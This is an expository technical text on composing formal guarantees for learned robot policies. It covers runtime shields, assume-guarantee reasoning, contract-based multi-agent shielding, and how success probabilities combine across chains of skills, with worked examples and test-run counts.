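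The learned policy assigns a probability to each action. At every step, the shield adjusts these numbers:

- It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
- For a co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the robot has taken that action.
- For an action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the robot last took an action from the group.

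It then rescales the numbers so they add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes, and the user can change it while the robot is running.

Suppose a robot's policy in the hall is to wait with probability 0.9 and drive to the shelf with probability 0.1, and the edge to the shelf is a live group. With γ = 0.1, after five visits to the hall without a trip to the shelf, the shield raises the weight on driving to the shelf from 0.1 to 0.6. After rescaling, the robot drives there with probability 0.4. If θ is 0.05, the shield removes waiting once the count reaches 170, so the robot must drive to the shelf. With γ = 1, this happens at a count of 17.

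The threshold makes the guarantee hold on every trace. Without it, an endless series of unlucky choices would still be possible, though with probability zero. The robot can also take a co-live action only finitely many times. With γ = 0.1, the limit is at most ten, because the action's adjusted probability is then zero or less.

The paper proves that a shielded policy satisfies the requirement from every state in the winning region, for any positive γ. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The guarantee covers every trace if random outcomes are modeled as an opponent's moves, and holds with probability 1 if they are modeled as random. The proof assumes that the original policy gives every action some positive probability, which a small change to the policy can ensure.

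A user can add requirements while the robot is running, and the shield combines their templates as before. The guarantee then holds only if the robot is in the joint winning region when the requirements are added. Anand and colleagues point out that most robots can retrace their steps, so they can usually still achieve a new goal from every safe place. But on the one-door floor, the robot can't satisfy "keep visiting the shelf" once it has entered the dock.

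Shielding can reduce the reward the policy was trained to collect. If the whole environment lies in the winning region, small enough values of γ and θ keep the loss in discounted reward below any chosen amount. The same holds for average reward with a recurring goal if the robot can also travel between any two states. Keeping the loss small then means longer gaps between visits to the goal.

Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off in FactoryBot, a simulated robot on grids from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. The policy was trained to maximise average reward, and the shield had to make the robot keep visiting a separate goal region. They used 383 random grids, and each run lasted 100,000 steps. They compared STARs with a simple method that adds some randomness to the policy. This method also satisfies the requirement with probability 1, because the robot eventually wanders into the goal region.

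At similar levels of reward, the robot visited the goal region much more often with STARs. Increasing γ led to more visits and less reward, and the effect was stronger when the goal was far from the rewarding area. The evaluation did not include the most closely related shields because those tools were not accessible. The goals users could add in FactoryBot were achievable from every safe cell, so these tests did not cover the difficult case in which a new requirement shrinks the winning region.

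A second test used LunarLander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft. The original policy landed the spacecraft safely but not always on the landing pad, and the shield's task was to guide it there. Because the simulation is continuous, the researchers divided its states into a grid and computed the template for the grid model. They provide recordings of landings with and without the shield, but no success rates. The guarantee applies to the grid model and carries over to the simulated spacecraft only if the model includes every transition that can occur in the simulation.

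## Skills that run side by side and rely on each other

A controller that treats everything around it as an opponent cannot handle tasks that need cooperation. When two robots share a workspace, each can instead rely on what the other's skill guarantees. Policies with separate controls can always run side by side if each guarantee concerns only that policy's own variables. Combining them is harder when each robot's guarantee depends on how the other behaves.

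### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee specification consists of an assumption *E* about a component's surroundings and a guarantee *M* that the component provides as long as *E* holds. Suppose two robot arms work at a shared bench, each in its own half. The left arm's skill stays in the left half as long as the right arm stays in the right half. If the right arm crosses the middle, the left arm dodges and may swing into the right half. The right arm's skill is the same, with left and right swapped.

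If only the left arm depended on the right, the proof would be simple. The right arm would stay in its half whatever happened, so the left arm's assumption would hold and it would stay in its half too. But each arm depends on the other. The circular rule starts from two premises, that the first guarantee holds if the second does and that the second holds if the first does, and concludes that both hold. This is not valid in ordinary logic, because both premises are also true when both guarantees fail. Whether it is valid for skills depends on the kind of guarantee.

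Abadi and Lamport (1995) illustrate this in *Conjoining Specifications* with two processes. One controls a variable *c* and repeatedly copies *d* into it, and the other controls *d* and repeatedly copies *c* into it. Both variables start at 0. To keep the timing simple, suppose both processes copy at every step, so each variable takes the other's previous value.

The first example is the guarantee "always 0". If *d* is always 0, then so is *c*, because *c* starts at 0 and only receives values of *d*. The same holds with *c* and *d* exchanged. The circular conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is correct.

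The circular argument fails for the guarantee "eventually 1". If *d* is ever 1, then *c* is 1 one step later, and vice versa, so each process again satisfies its specification, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

The arms show the same difference. Both start in their own halves, so neither ever has to dodge, and both stay in them forever. But suppose each arm is holding a part and puts it down only after the other has put down its own. Each arm will eventually put down its part if the other does, but neither can go first, so both wait forever.

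### Why the circular rule works for safety

For safety properties, the rule is valid if each component keeps its guarantee at least one step longer than its assumption holds. Abadi and Lamport express this with an operator, written here as *E* ⊳⁺ *M*. It is true of a trace under two conditions:

- For every *n* ≥ 0, if *E* holds for the first *n* states, then *M* holds for the first *n* + 1 states.
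- If *E* holds for the whole trace, so does *M*.

A property holds for a finite sequence of states if some continuation satisfies it. The empty sequence counts as satisfying every property, so the case *n* = 0 requires *M* to hold in the first state whatever the surroundings do.

Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be safety properties, and suppose a trace satisfies both *M*₂ ⊳⁺ *M*₁ and *M*₁ ⊳⁺ *M*₂. By induction on *n*, both properties hold for the first *n* states. The case *n* = 0 is trivial. If both hold for the first *n* states, the first specification implies that *M*₁ holds for the first *n* + 1 states, and the second implies the same for *M*₂. Both properties therefore hold for every finite prefix and, because they are safety properties, for the whole trace. So neither component can break its guarantee first, and the two cannot break their guarantees at the same step.

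The plain implication "if *E* holds for the whole trace, so does *M*" is too weak for this proof. It does not constrain the order of violations, so it allows any trace in which both arms cross the middle at some point. An intermediate version, in which *M* holds at least as long as *E*, still allows both arms to cross at the same step. The table shows which traces are compatible with both arms' specifications under each version.

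| Trace | Implication | At least as long | One step longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arm crosses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Left crosses at step 3, right never | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Left crosses at step 3, right at step 5 | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Both cross at step 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

Abadi and Lamport argue that the strongest version is no harder for an actual component to satisfy than the implication. A component could satisfy the implication but not the strongest version only if it broke its guarantee first and its environment broke the assumption later, and it cannot predict that the environment will do so.

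The stronger version requires guarantees that a component can keep for one more step by itself. "The left arm stays in the left half" qualifies because only the left arm's movement can violate it, but "the arms never touch" doesn't, because both arms could move to the same spot in the same step. If only one arm can move at a time, and each arm's guarantee concerns only its own position, no single step can break both guarantees. The intermediate version is enough in that case because it implies the strongest one.

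### Why it fails for liveness

The induction works by finding the first step at which a guarantee fails. The guarantee "eventually 1" has no such step, since any finite sequence of zeros can still be followed by a 1. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission", which do not happen at any particular instant.

The same is true of every liveness property. Every finite sequence satisfies it in the sense used above, so the first condition in the definition of ⊳⁺ is always met and only the plain implication remains. For two liveness properties, the circular specifications therefore guarantee only that both hold or both fail.

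### Repairs for goals

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem allows guarantees to include goals but, in practice, requires assumptions to be safety properties. If the safety parts of all the guarantees together imply every component's assumption, then all the guarantees hold in full. The proof first shows by induction that the safety parts hold forever, so every assumption holds for the whole trace. Each component's specification then implies the rest of its guarantee, including its goals.

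For example, suppose the left arm is guaranteed to stay in its half and keep finishing parts, assuming only that the right arm stays in its own half. If the right arm has the matching specification, both arms stay in their halves and keep finishing parts.

Abadi and Lamport's example computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. Starting from 18 and 12, *a* becomes 6, then *b* becomes 6, and both stay at 6. In a more realistic version, the first process copies *b* into a private variable before subtracting it. This is correct only if *b* does not change while *a* is larger, which is a safety assumption. The second process satisfies it because it changes *b* only when *b* is larger. The goal that both numbers eventually equal the greatest common divisor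 therefore survives, even though each process relies on the other.

The theorem does not cover an arm that relies on the other arm's progress. Abadi and Lamport suggest moving such a dependence into the guarantee, as in "if the right arm eventually puts down its part, so does the left". The engineer must then prove separately that these conditional guarantees together imply the goal. The guarantees of the two waiting arms do not imply it, so the theorem gives no false result.

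*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) gives a rule that lets components rely on each other's progress, provided they rely only on earlier requests. The rule proves statements of the form G *p* ("*p* always holds"), where *p* may itself contain "eventually". For example, in "every order is eventually completed", *p* is "if an order arrives now, it will eventually be completed". No finite run shows that *p* has failed at time *t*. Induction over time still works because, if some orders are never completed, one of them arrived first, and *p* first fails when that order arrives.

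To prove *p* at time *t*, the rule allows assuming any of the statements, including *p* itself, at all times before *t*. At time *t* itself, it allows assuming only statements that come before *p* in a fixed order with no infinite descending chains. If Δ stands for the assumptions about earlier times and Θ for those about time *t*, the proof obligation is ¬(Δ U (Θ ∧ ¬*p*)). This means that *p* never fails at a moment when Θ holds and Δ has held at every earlier moment.

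If each obligation holds, no statement ever fails. Suppose one did, and consider the first time at which any statement fails. Of the statements that fail then, take the one that comes earliest in the order. Everything in its Δ held at all earlier times, and everything in its Θ holds at this time, so its failure violates its obligation.

McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions as soon as their inputs are ready rather than in program order. An instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, and those inputs are the results of other instructions, so "inputs eventually arrive" and "instructions eventually finish" depend on each other. But an instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. The proof that inputs arrive at time *t* therefore needs to assume only that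 instructions finish up to time *t* − 1, and the proof that instructions finish at time *t* can assume that inputs arrive at time *t*.

This reduced the problem to five checks with at most 20 state variables each, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, waiting instructions and execution units, provided the circuits that allocate the hardware are fair.

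The rule does not prove the false claim about the copying processes. At time 0 there are no earlier moments, so at least one of "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1" needs a proof that does not rely on the other, and no such proof exists.

The simplest way to remove the circular dependency is to put the goals in a fixed order. If the left arm puts down its part without waiting, the right arm's assumption is true, so the right arm puts down its part too. This reasoning is valid for every temporal property because each guarantee is proved before anything relies on it. However, it requires changing the design so that one arm acts first.

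"Eventually" with a deadline is a safety property, so the circular rule applies. Adding deadlines also makes the mistake in the copying example easier to see. If *d* is 1 by step 10, the first process guarantees only that *c* is 1 by step 11. The second process can guarantee that *d* is 1 by step 10 only if *c* is 1 by step 9, so each guarantee comes too late to serve as the other's assumption.

When the timing does fit, we can use deadlines to prove that the skills will keep making progress forever. Suppose the left arm lays a glued part on the bench, and the right arm fits the part and clears the bench. Each arm can do its job within 20 seconds of the other finishing, provided the other was on time, because the glue sets if either is late. The bench is clear at the start, so the left arm can lay the first part on time without relying on the right arm. Meeting each later deadline depends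 only on meeting the earlier ones, so no deadline can be the first one missed, and the arms process parts forever.

### What the rules can and cannot prove

A proof rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010), Namjoshi and Trefler studied rules of this kind and found that the non-circular chain is both sound and complete. They also found that a circular rule derived from McMillan's work and Abadi and Lamport's rule for splitting up a system are sound but not complete.

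The counterexample to the first of these rules consists of two programs that juggle four tokens. Each program has a left and a right hand, and at every step all four hands pass their tokens around a circle. All four start with a token, so the left hands always hold one. The rule cannot prove this from statements about the left hands alone, because what a left hand holds next depends on the other program's right hand, which the assumptions do not mention. Adding the claim that the right hands always hold a token makes the proof work. Similarly, a set of safe states may have to shrink before it becomes an invariant set.

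The counterexample to Abadi and Lamport's rule concerns a goal. Suppose the right arm keeps putting parts in a tray and leaves each one there until the left arm has taken it. If the left arm keeps checking the tray, it takes infinitely many parts. But this depends on the right arm's continued progress, which is not a safety property, so it cannot be an assumption in the rule. The example is not even circular, because the right arm keeps supplying parts whatever the left arm does.

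Abadi and Lamport stated that their rule is complete but called this "of no significance". Their statement is trivially true if the whole system may count as a single component, because the rule then amounts to a direct proof. They may have meant this, which would explain why they attached so little importance to it.

Namjoshi and Trefler also give a circular rule that is both sound and complete. To prove that *g*₁ and *g*₂ always hold, the user picks two helper properties, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and proves two statements about individual components:

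- If *h*₂ and *g*₂ have held at every earlier moment, the first component ensures *h*₁ now, and it ensures *g*₁ now if *h*₂ also holds now.
- The second component ensures the same with the indices exchanged.

By induction, both helpers hold at every moment, so *g*₁ and *g*₂ do too. For the jugglers, the helpers are the claims about the right hands. For the tray, *h*₂ is "the right arm keeps supplying parts". Suitable helpers always exist, and they need to mention only variables that the components share, provided that any assumption about the outside world does the same. But the existence proof builds them from a complete description of what each component can do, so the user still has to find simple ones.

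The paper also shows how to turn any proof by this circular rule into a non-circular one, and the reverse. For LTL properties, circular reasoning is therefore a convenience, since a well-chosen chain can prove anything it can.

### Contracts for teams of learned policies

Researchers have used these ideas to build shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to act in the same environment. A central shield can inspect all the agents' actions together, but it needs communication while the agents are running. Separate shields avoid this, but each must be safe against anything the other agents may do.

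Suppose each arm can reach into the middle of the bench or hold back, and the only danger is that both reach at once. A central shield allows the other three combinations. Separate shields have to stop each arm from ever reaching, because the other arm might reach at the same time. If the right arm is guaranteed to hold back, the left arm can reach at any time.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* uses such commitments but avoids circularity by putting the agents in a fixed order. Each agent's shield may rely only on the guarantees of earlier agents. The user must supply the guarantees, and the method computes a shield for each agent. The agents don't have to communicate while they run.

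Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow circular reliance and search for the commitments automatically. A contract assigns each agent one safety formula. The method checks each candidate contract as follows:

1. Check that the agents' formulas together imply the safety requirement for the whole team.
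2. Translate each formula into an automaton and combine the automata with a finite model of the environment.
3. Run the backward search that repaired two conflicting action filters, starting from the combined states in which no agent has violated its formula. Here a state remains only if each agent has a nonempty list of actions of its own and every combination of listed actions is certain to stay within the remaining states.
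4. Accept the contract if the starting state remains.

The soundness proof again uses induction on time. The circular reliance causes no problem because the search checks all the commitments at once. Each agent must also be able to work out its current list from what it observes.

During training, the system measures the reward under different certified contracts and increasingly uses those with higher reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, when the environment resets to a starting state that the new contract covers. Switching mid-episode could leave the team outside the new contract's safe set.

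Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. The table shows how many contracts the search considered and certified, and whether separate shields could enforce the team's requirement without contracts.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Considered | Certified | Separate shields possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
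| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can return until an agent reaches the goal | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE | Robots give way to requested deliveries | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to the goal. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, since the others might step off their plates and trap it. Under the certified contract, each holder commits to staying on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

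Where separate shields were possible, contracts led to higher rewards, approaching those of a learner with central control. The evidence comes from three training runs per setting in small environments, such as a 5 × 5 grid with two agents. In Pressure Plate, the search considered only two contracts, so that result shows that a good commitment helps, but not that the search can find one among many.

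The commitments are all safety properties, so they cannot ensure progress. A holder can commit to staying on its plate but not to reaching it, which the agents have to learn from the reward. Adalat and colleagues also prove that the method can recover the best safe policy, but only if one of the certified contracts permits it.

### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for connecting components, including in loops. In its basic form, each component is a machine whose output depends only on its current state. A certificate for the machine consists of a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

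- From a safe state, every input that satisfies the assumption leads to another safe state.
- In every safe state, the output satisfies the guarantee.

The safe states form an invariant set as long as the inputs satisfy the machine's assumption. A system of connected machines is safe if the machines' guarantees, together with any assumption about outside inputs, imply every machine's assumption.

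Loops are harmless because each machine's inputs affect its outputs only after a delay. If all machines are in safe states now, their current outputs satisfy the guarantees, so their current inputs satisfy the assumptions, and all machines are in safe states at the next step. This is the "one step longer" condition again. If an output could depend on the input at the same step, the argument would be circular.

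Capucci and Myers extend the framework to continuous systems and Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system approaches rest. If a component has inputs, a suitable function shows that it stays close to rest as long as the inputs are small. They develop the mathematics and leave practical verification tools to future work.

Such bounds can let two components rely on each other and still make progress. For example, suppose two arms on the same bench shake each other. At each step, an arm's vibration is at most half its own previous value plus a quarter of the other arm's. If both vibrations are at most 1 mm now, both are at most 0.75 mm after one step and 0.75ⁿ mm after *n* steps. Each of these bounds is a safety property, so the circular argument is valid, and together they imply that the vibration dies away. If the arms affected each other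 more strongly, with a factor of 0.6 instead of a quarter, the bound would grow by 10% at every step and the argument would no longer show that the arms come to rest.

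## Combining guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A robot whose wheels sometimes slip may have no policy that is certain to reach the shelf. Its guarantee then includes a probability threshold, such as "the robot reaches the shelf with probability at least 0.95".

A policy and a start state together determine a probability distribution over traces, and this threshold applies to that distribution, not to a single trace. In any one run the robot either reaches the shelf or doesn't, and a policy that succeeds in 95% of runs can produce the same trace as one that succeeds in 5%. The closure results for sets of traces therefore do not carry over to thresholds, even when one policy meets every threshold.

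### Several requirements on one policy

Suppose a policy satisfies φ₁ with probability *p* and φ₂ with probability *q*. A run that violates φ₁ ∧ φ₂ violates at least one of the two, and the probability of this is at most (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*). The conjunction therefore holds with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. It cannot hold more often than either part. Similar reasoning for "or" completes the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

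| Combination | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability | Range for *p* = *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | *p* + *q* − 1, or 0 if this is negative | The smaller of *p* and *q* | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | The larger of *p* and *q* | *p* + *q*, or 1 if this is larger | 0.95 to 1 |

Where the probability that both requirements hold falls within this range depends on how often they fail in the same run. If a flat battery causes every failure, both fail in the same 5% of runs, and the conjunction holds with probability 0.95. If they never fail in the same run, the probability drops to 0.90. Independent failures would give 0.9025, but two requirements on the same robot share a battery, a floor and a set of sensors, so assuming independence requires justification.

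With more requirements, the failure probabilities keep adding up. For twenty requirements that each hold with probability 0.95, they sum to 1, so the lower bound on the probability that all twenty hold is 0. A real policy can reach this bound. Suppose a robot has to water twenty plants, but its tank holds enough for only nineteen, so it skips one at random in each run. Each plant gets water with probability 0.95, but the robot never waters all twenty. To guarantee 0.95 for the whole list from separate thresholds, the engineer needs 0.9975 for each plant. It is often easier to measure the conjunction directly by counting the runs in which the robot waters every plant.

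A policy that satisfies each of countably many requirements with probability 1 also satisfies their conjunction with probability 1, because failure probabilities of zero add up to zero. This does not hold for any threshold below 1. With a threshold of 0.999999 for each requirement, the lower bound for the conjunction of a million requirements is 0.

A probability threshold on an "or" formula is weaker than the same threshold on one of its parts. If a lift takes the robot to the shelf or to the dock with equal probability, the robot satisfies F *a* ∨ F *b* with probability 1 but each goal with probability only 0.5. A policy can also miss the threshold for both a formula and its negation. For example, a policy that reaches the shelf half the time misses the 0.95 threshold for both F *a* and G ¬*a*.

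### Two policies and the trade-off between their goals

The Fréchet bounds assume a single distribution over traces, so they do not apply to guarantees for two different policies. On the two-door floor, π_a and π_b each reach their own goal with probability 1, so the formula *p* + *q* − 1 would give a probability of 1 for reaching both. But no policy can reach both goals, so the true probability is 0.

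The controller can still divide its probability between the goals. If it tosses a coin at the start and follows π_a on heads and π_b on tails, it reaches each goal with probability 0.5. Multi-objective model checking studies which pairs of probabilities are possible in general. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) developed it for temporal properties in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The method takes a model of the environment, a list of properties and a threshold for each, and determines whether one policy can meet all the thresholds. It looks for a new policy and does not need the existing skills.

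Their introductory example has one decision with three possible actions:

| Action | Probability of reaching *a* | Probability of reaching *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing at random between actions can achieve any weighted average of the rows. For example, taking action 3 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4 reaches *a* with probability 0.30 and *b* with probability 0.62, which meets thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.3 cannot both be met. They require five times the probability of *a* plus the probability of *b* to be at least 3.05, but this sum is at most 3 for every action and therefore for every mixture. The Pareto curve is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair improves on. Here it consists of two straight segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (0,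 0.8).

Each pair gives the probability of reaching each goal separately, not the probability of reaching both in the same run. If the robot has to stay wherever it arrives, action 3 takes it to each goal half the time and never to both. An engineer who needs both in one run has to add F *a* ∧ F *b* to the list of properties, with its own threshold.

For goals where the robot stays once it arrives, the computation is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for which efficient algorithms exist. Its main variables *y*(*v*, *m*) stand for the expected number of times the robot takes action *m* in state *v*. After the removal of states from which no goal is reachable, the constraints are:

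- In every state that is not a goal, expected departures minus expected arrivals equal the probability of starting there.
- For each goal, the expected arrivals are at least the required threshold. Since the robot arrives at most once, this number is the probability of reaching the goal.
- No variable is negative.

If a solution exists, the policy takes each action in *v* with probability proportional to *y*(*v*, *m*). If none exists, no policy meets the thresholds, however much memory it uses.

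Etessami and colleagues reduce all other LTL properties to this case. The resulting policies may need memory as well as randomness. Suppose a robot stands at a shelf next to a one-way door to the dock, where *a* holds only at the shelf and *b* only at the dock. The robot has to satisfy GF *a* and GF *b* each with positive probability. If a memoryless robot leaves with some fixed positive probability at every step, it will eventually leave, so GF *a* has probability 0. If it never leaves, GF *b* has probability 0. The robot therefore has to toss a coin once to decide whether to stay or leave, and remember the result.

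Deciding whether a list of thresholds is achievable takes time polynomial in the size of the model but up to doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder because, even with two goals, the number of its corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues therefore compute an approximate curve that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of every achievable combination. This takes time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε.

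They also use multi-objective queries for assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose one component's output satisfies φ₂ with probability at least *r*₂ whenever its input satisfies φ₁ with probability at least *r*₁. Suppose a second component's output satisfies φ₃ with probability at least *r*₃ whenever its input meets the threshold for φ₂. In sequence, the two components guarantee φ₃ with probability at least *r*₃ whenever the first input meets the threshold for φ₁. The second component's guarantee already allows for inputs that sometimes violate φ₂, so the engineer doesn't multiply *r*₂ by *r*₃. The rule applies only when the first component influences the second and not the reverse.

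### The product rule for sequences

When skills are chained, a skill's guarantee usually applies only if the previous skill succeeded, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose π₁ reaches its target *T*₁ with probability at least *p*₁ from every state in *I*₁, and π₂ reaches *T*₂ with probability at least *p*₂ from every state in *I*₂. If every state in which π₁ can successfully stop lies in *I*₂, then π₁ followed by π₂ succeeds with probability at least *p*₁*p*₂ from every state in *I*₁.

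To prove this, we add up the ways in which the sequence can succeed, one for each handoff state *s*:

P(success) = Σₛ P(π₁ stops in *s*) · P(π₂ succeeds from *s*) ≥ *p*₂ · Σₛ P(π₁ stops in *s*) ≥ *p*₁*p*₂.

The first inequality replaces each of π₂'s success probabilities with its lower bound *p*₂, and the second uses π₁'s guarantee. Repeating the argument extends the rule to longer chains. The rule does not assume that the skills fail independently, because *p*₂ is a lower bound for every handoff state, including those that π₁ reaches only when it performs poorly.

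The product rule can fail when *p*₂ is an average over start states. Suppose the shelf has twenty parking bays, and π₂ always succeeds from nineteen of them and never from the twentieth. In tests that start from a random bay, π₂ succeeds with probability 0.95. If π₁ always parks in the twentieth bay, the sequence never succeeds, although the product rule with *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 0.95 gives 0.95.

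The average is valid if the test starts follow the same distribution as the actual handoffs. If they differ, the engineer can still use it by bounding how much more likely any bay is in operation than in the tests. If no bay is more than κ times as likely, each contributes at most κ times as much to the failure probability of π₂ as it did in the tests, so that probability is at most κ times the measured average. In the example κ is 20, so the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which correctly allows for complete failure.

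Small losses per skill become large over a long chain:

| Skills in the chain | Success of the chain if each skill has 0.95 | Needed per skill for 0.95 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

Retrying a failed skill can make up for much of this. If a failed skill always leaves the robot in a state where the skill can start again, one retry reduces its failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a chain of ten such skills succeeds with probability at least 0.975. Retrying doesn't help if the failure was a collision or led to a dead end.

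### How many test runs a chain needs

If a skill's true success probability is below *p*, the probability that it passes all *n* independent test runs is less than *p*ⁿ. To establish with 95% confidence that the success probability is at least *p*, the engineer needs *n* large enough that *p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This takes 59 runs without a failure for *p* = 0.95 and 598 for *p* = 0.995.

A chain of ten needs ten such claims to be true. If all ten skills fell just short of 0.995, each would have about a 5% chance of passing 598 runs, and the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. To have 95% confidence in all ten claims together, the engineer can allow each test a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Each skill then has to pass 1,058 runs. To be likely to pass, a skill has to be much better than 0.995. Even one with a true success rate of 0.9999 would fail the test about one time in ten.

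| Claim to establish with 95% confidence | Failure-free runs per skill |
|---|---|
| One skill succeeds with probability at least 0.95 | 59 |
| One skill succeeds with probability at least 0.995 | 598 |
| Each of ten skills succeeds with probability at least 0.995 | 1,058 |
| The success probabilities of ten skills multiply to at least 0.95 | 59 |

The guarantee in the last row requires far fewer runs because it doesn't cover any skill individually. The probability that all ten skills pass *n* runs each is (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₀)ⁿ. If the product is below 0.95, this probability is less than 0.95ⁿ, so 59 runs per skill are enough, or 590 in total. Running the complete chain 59 times involves the same number of skill executions and also starts each skill from realistic handoff states. Certifying the skills separately is worth the extra runs if the engineer wants to reuse them in other chains.

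Testing each skill separately from random start states establishes only its average success rate, whereas the product rule needs a bound for every handoff state. If each of ten skills has twenty possible handoff states, there are 200 bounds to establish, each requiring 1,655 failure-free runs, for a total of 331,000 runs. If positions vary continuously, no finite number of runs can test them all, so the engineer needs a proof or an assumption that nearby positions have similar success rates.

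### Learning skills to meet a threshold

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) applies the product rule during training. Each skill has sets of entry and exit states and a time limit, and one skill may follow another only if the handoff condition holds. A high-level model treats each skill *c* as one action that succeeds with probability *p_c* and otherwise ends the task in failure. The paper proves that if each skill *c* succeeds with probability at least *p_c* from every entry state, the real system performs at least as well as this model predicts.

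The training program uses the theorem in reverse, starting with the overall requirement and solving an optimisation problem for the smallest values of *p_c* that would satisfy it. It then trains the skill that is furthest below its target. If a skill uses up its training budget without reaching the target, the program fixes that skill's *p_c* at the measured rate and calculates new targets for the others.

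The researchers tested this in a labyrinth with twelve skills, where each action had a 10% chance of producing the result of a different one. The robot had to reach the exit with probability at least 0.95. The shortest route used four skills and passed through rooms with lava. One of these skills needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so training the other three skills better could not have raised the route to 0.95. The program switched to a detour of five skills with targets of 0.99 each, which would give about 0.951 (0.99⁵) for the whole route. The whole process took under two million training steps, compared with about thirty million for a single policy trained on the entire task. The researchers point out that this comparison isn't fair, because their method received the entry and exit states in advance.

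They estimated each success rate from 300 runs with randomly sampled entry states. These estimates do not establish the theorem's premise. A skill that fails three times in 300 runs has a measured rate of 0.99, but at 95% confidence its true average could be as low as about 0.974, and five such skills would give only about 0.88. They also ran the complete system during training, and its measured success closely matched the predictions, which is better evidence for the 0.95. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary and Samyal, 2023) keeps both the theorem and the automatic updating of targets.

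AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues' system for repairing faulty handoff regions, applies the user's threshold *p* to each skill separately. If each of the five skills on a path just meets *p* = 0.95, the product rule guarantees a success probability of only 0.77 for the path. To guarantee *p* for the whole task, the user has to set a higher threshold for each skill. Removing start states from which a skill often fails raises the lower bound on that skill's success probability, but it also gives the preceding skill a smaller target, which may lower the preceding skill's success rate.

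### Proving the probability for a learned skill

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces test runs with proofs. Its method, CLAPS, trains each skill together with a second neural network, which assigns a nonnegative number *V* to every state. *V* is at most 1 in every start state and at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1. Until the robot reaches its target or *V* exceeds λ, the expected value of *V* falls by at least a fixed amount at each step. The researchers call such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale.

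*V* cannot fall forever without becoming negative, so with probability 1 the run reaches either the target or a state where *V* is at least λ. The expected value of *V* starts at 1 or less and never rises. If runs reach such a state with probability *r*, those runs contribute at least *r*λ to the expected value, so *r* is at most 1/λ. The skill therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

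Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by accounting for how long a failure takes. Each step also multiplies the expected value of *V* by at most some factor γ < 1. If *V* can change only by a limited amount in one step, it needs at least *N* steps to climb from 1 to λ, and by then its expected value is at most γᴺ. The success probability is therefore at least 1 − γᴺ/λ. In their example with λ = 100, the bound rises from 0.99 to 0.9987. For a chain of ten skills, it would rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

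These certificates satisfy the condition of the product rule because each skill's bound holds from every state in its start region, which is the preceding skill's target. CLAPS multiplies the bounds along each path of the SpectRL task graph. Where several paths lead to the same region, it keeps the one with the highest product. It skips skills whose start region already has a product below the overall threshold, since another factor cannot raise it.

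In a simulated building with nine rooms and random disturbances, an earlier method could not certify any success probability for a single policy that crossed the whole building. CLAPS certified a route of three skills. The lower bounds on their success probabilities were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a lower bound of 33.0% for the route. The true rate may be much higher, since the robot never entered an unsafe area in the plotted runs. Certifying the route at 95% would require a bound of about 98.3% for each skill. CLAPS also needs a known model of the robot's motion and of the disturbances, and it may fail to find a certificate even for a good policy.

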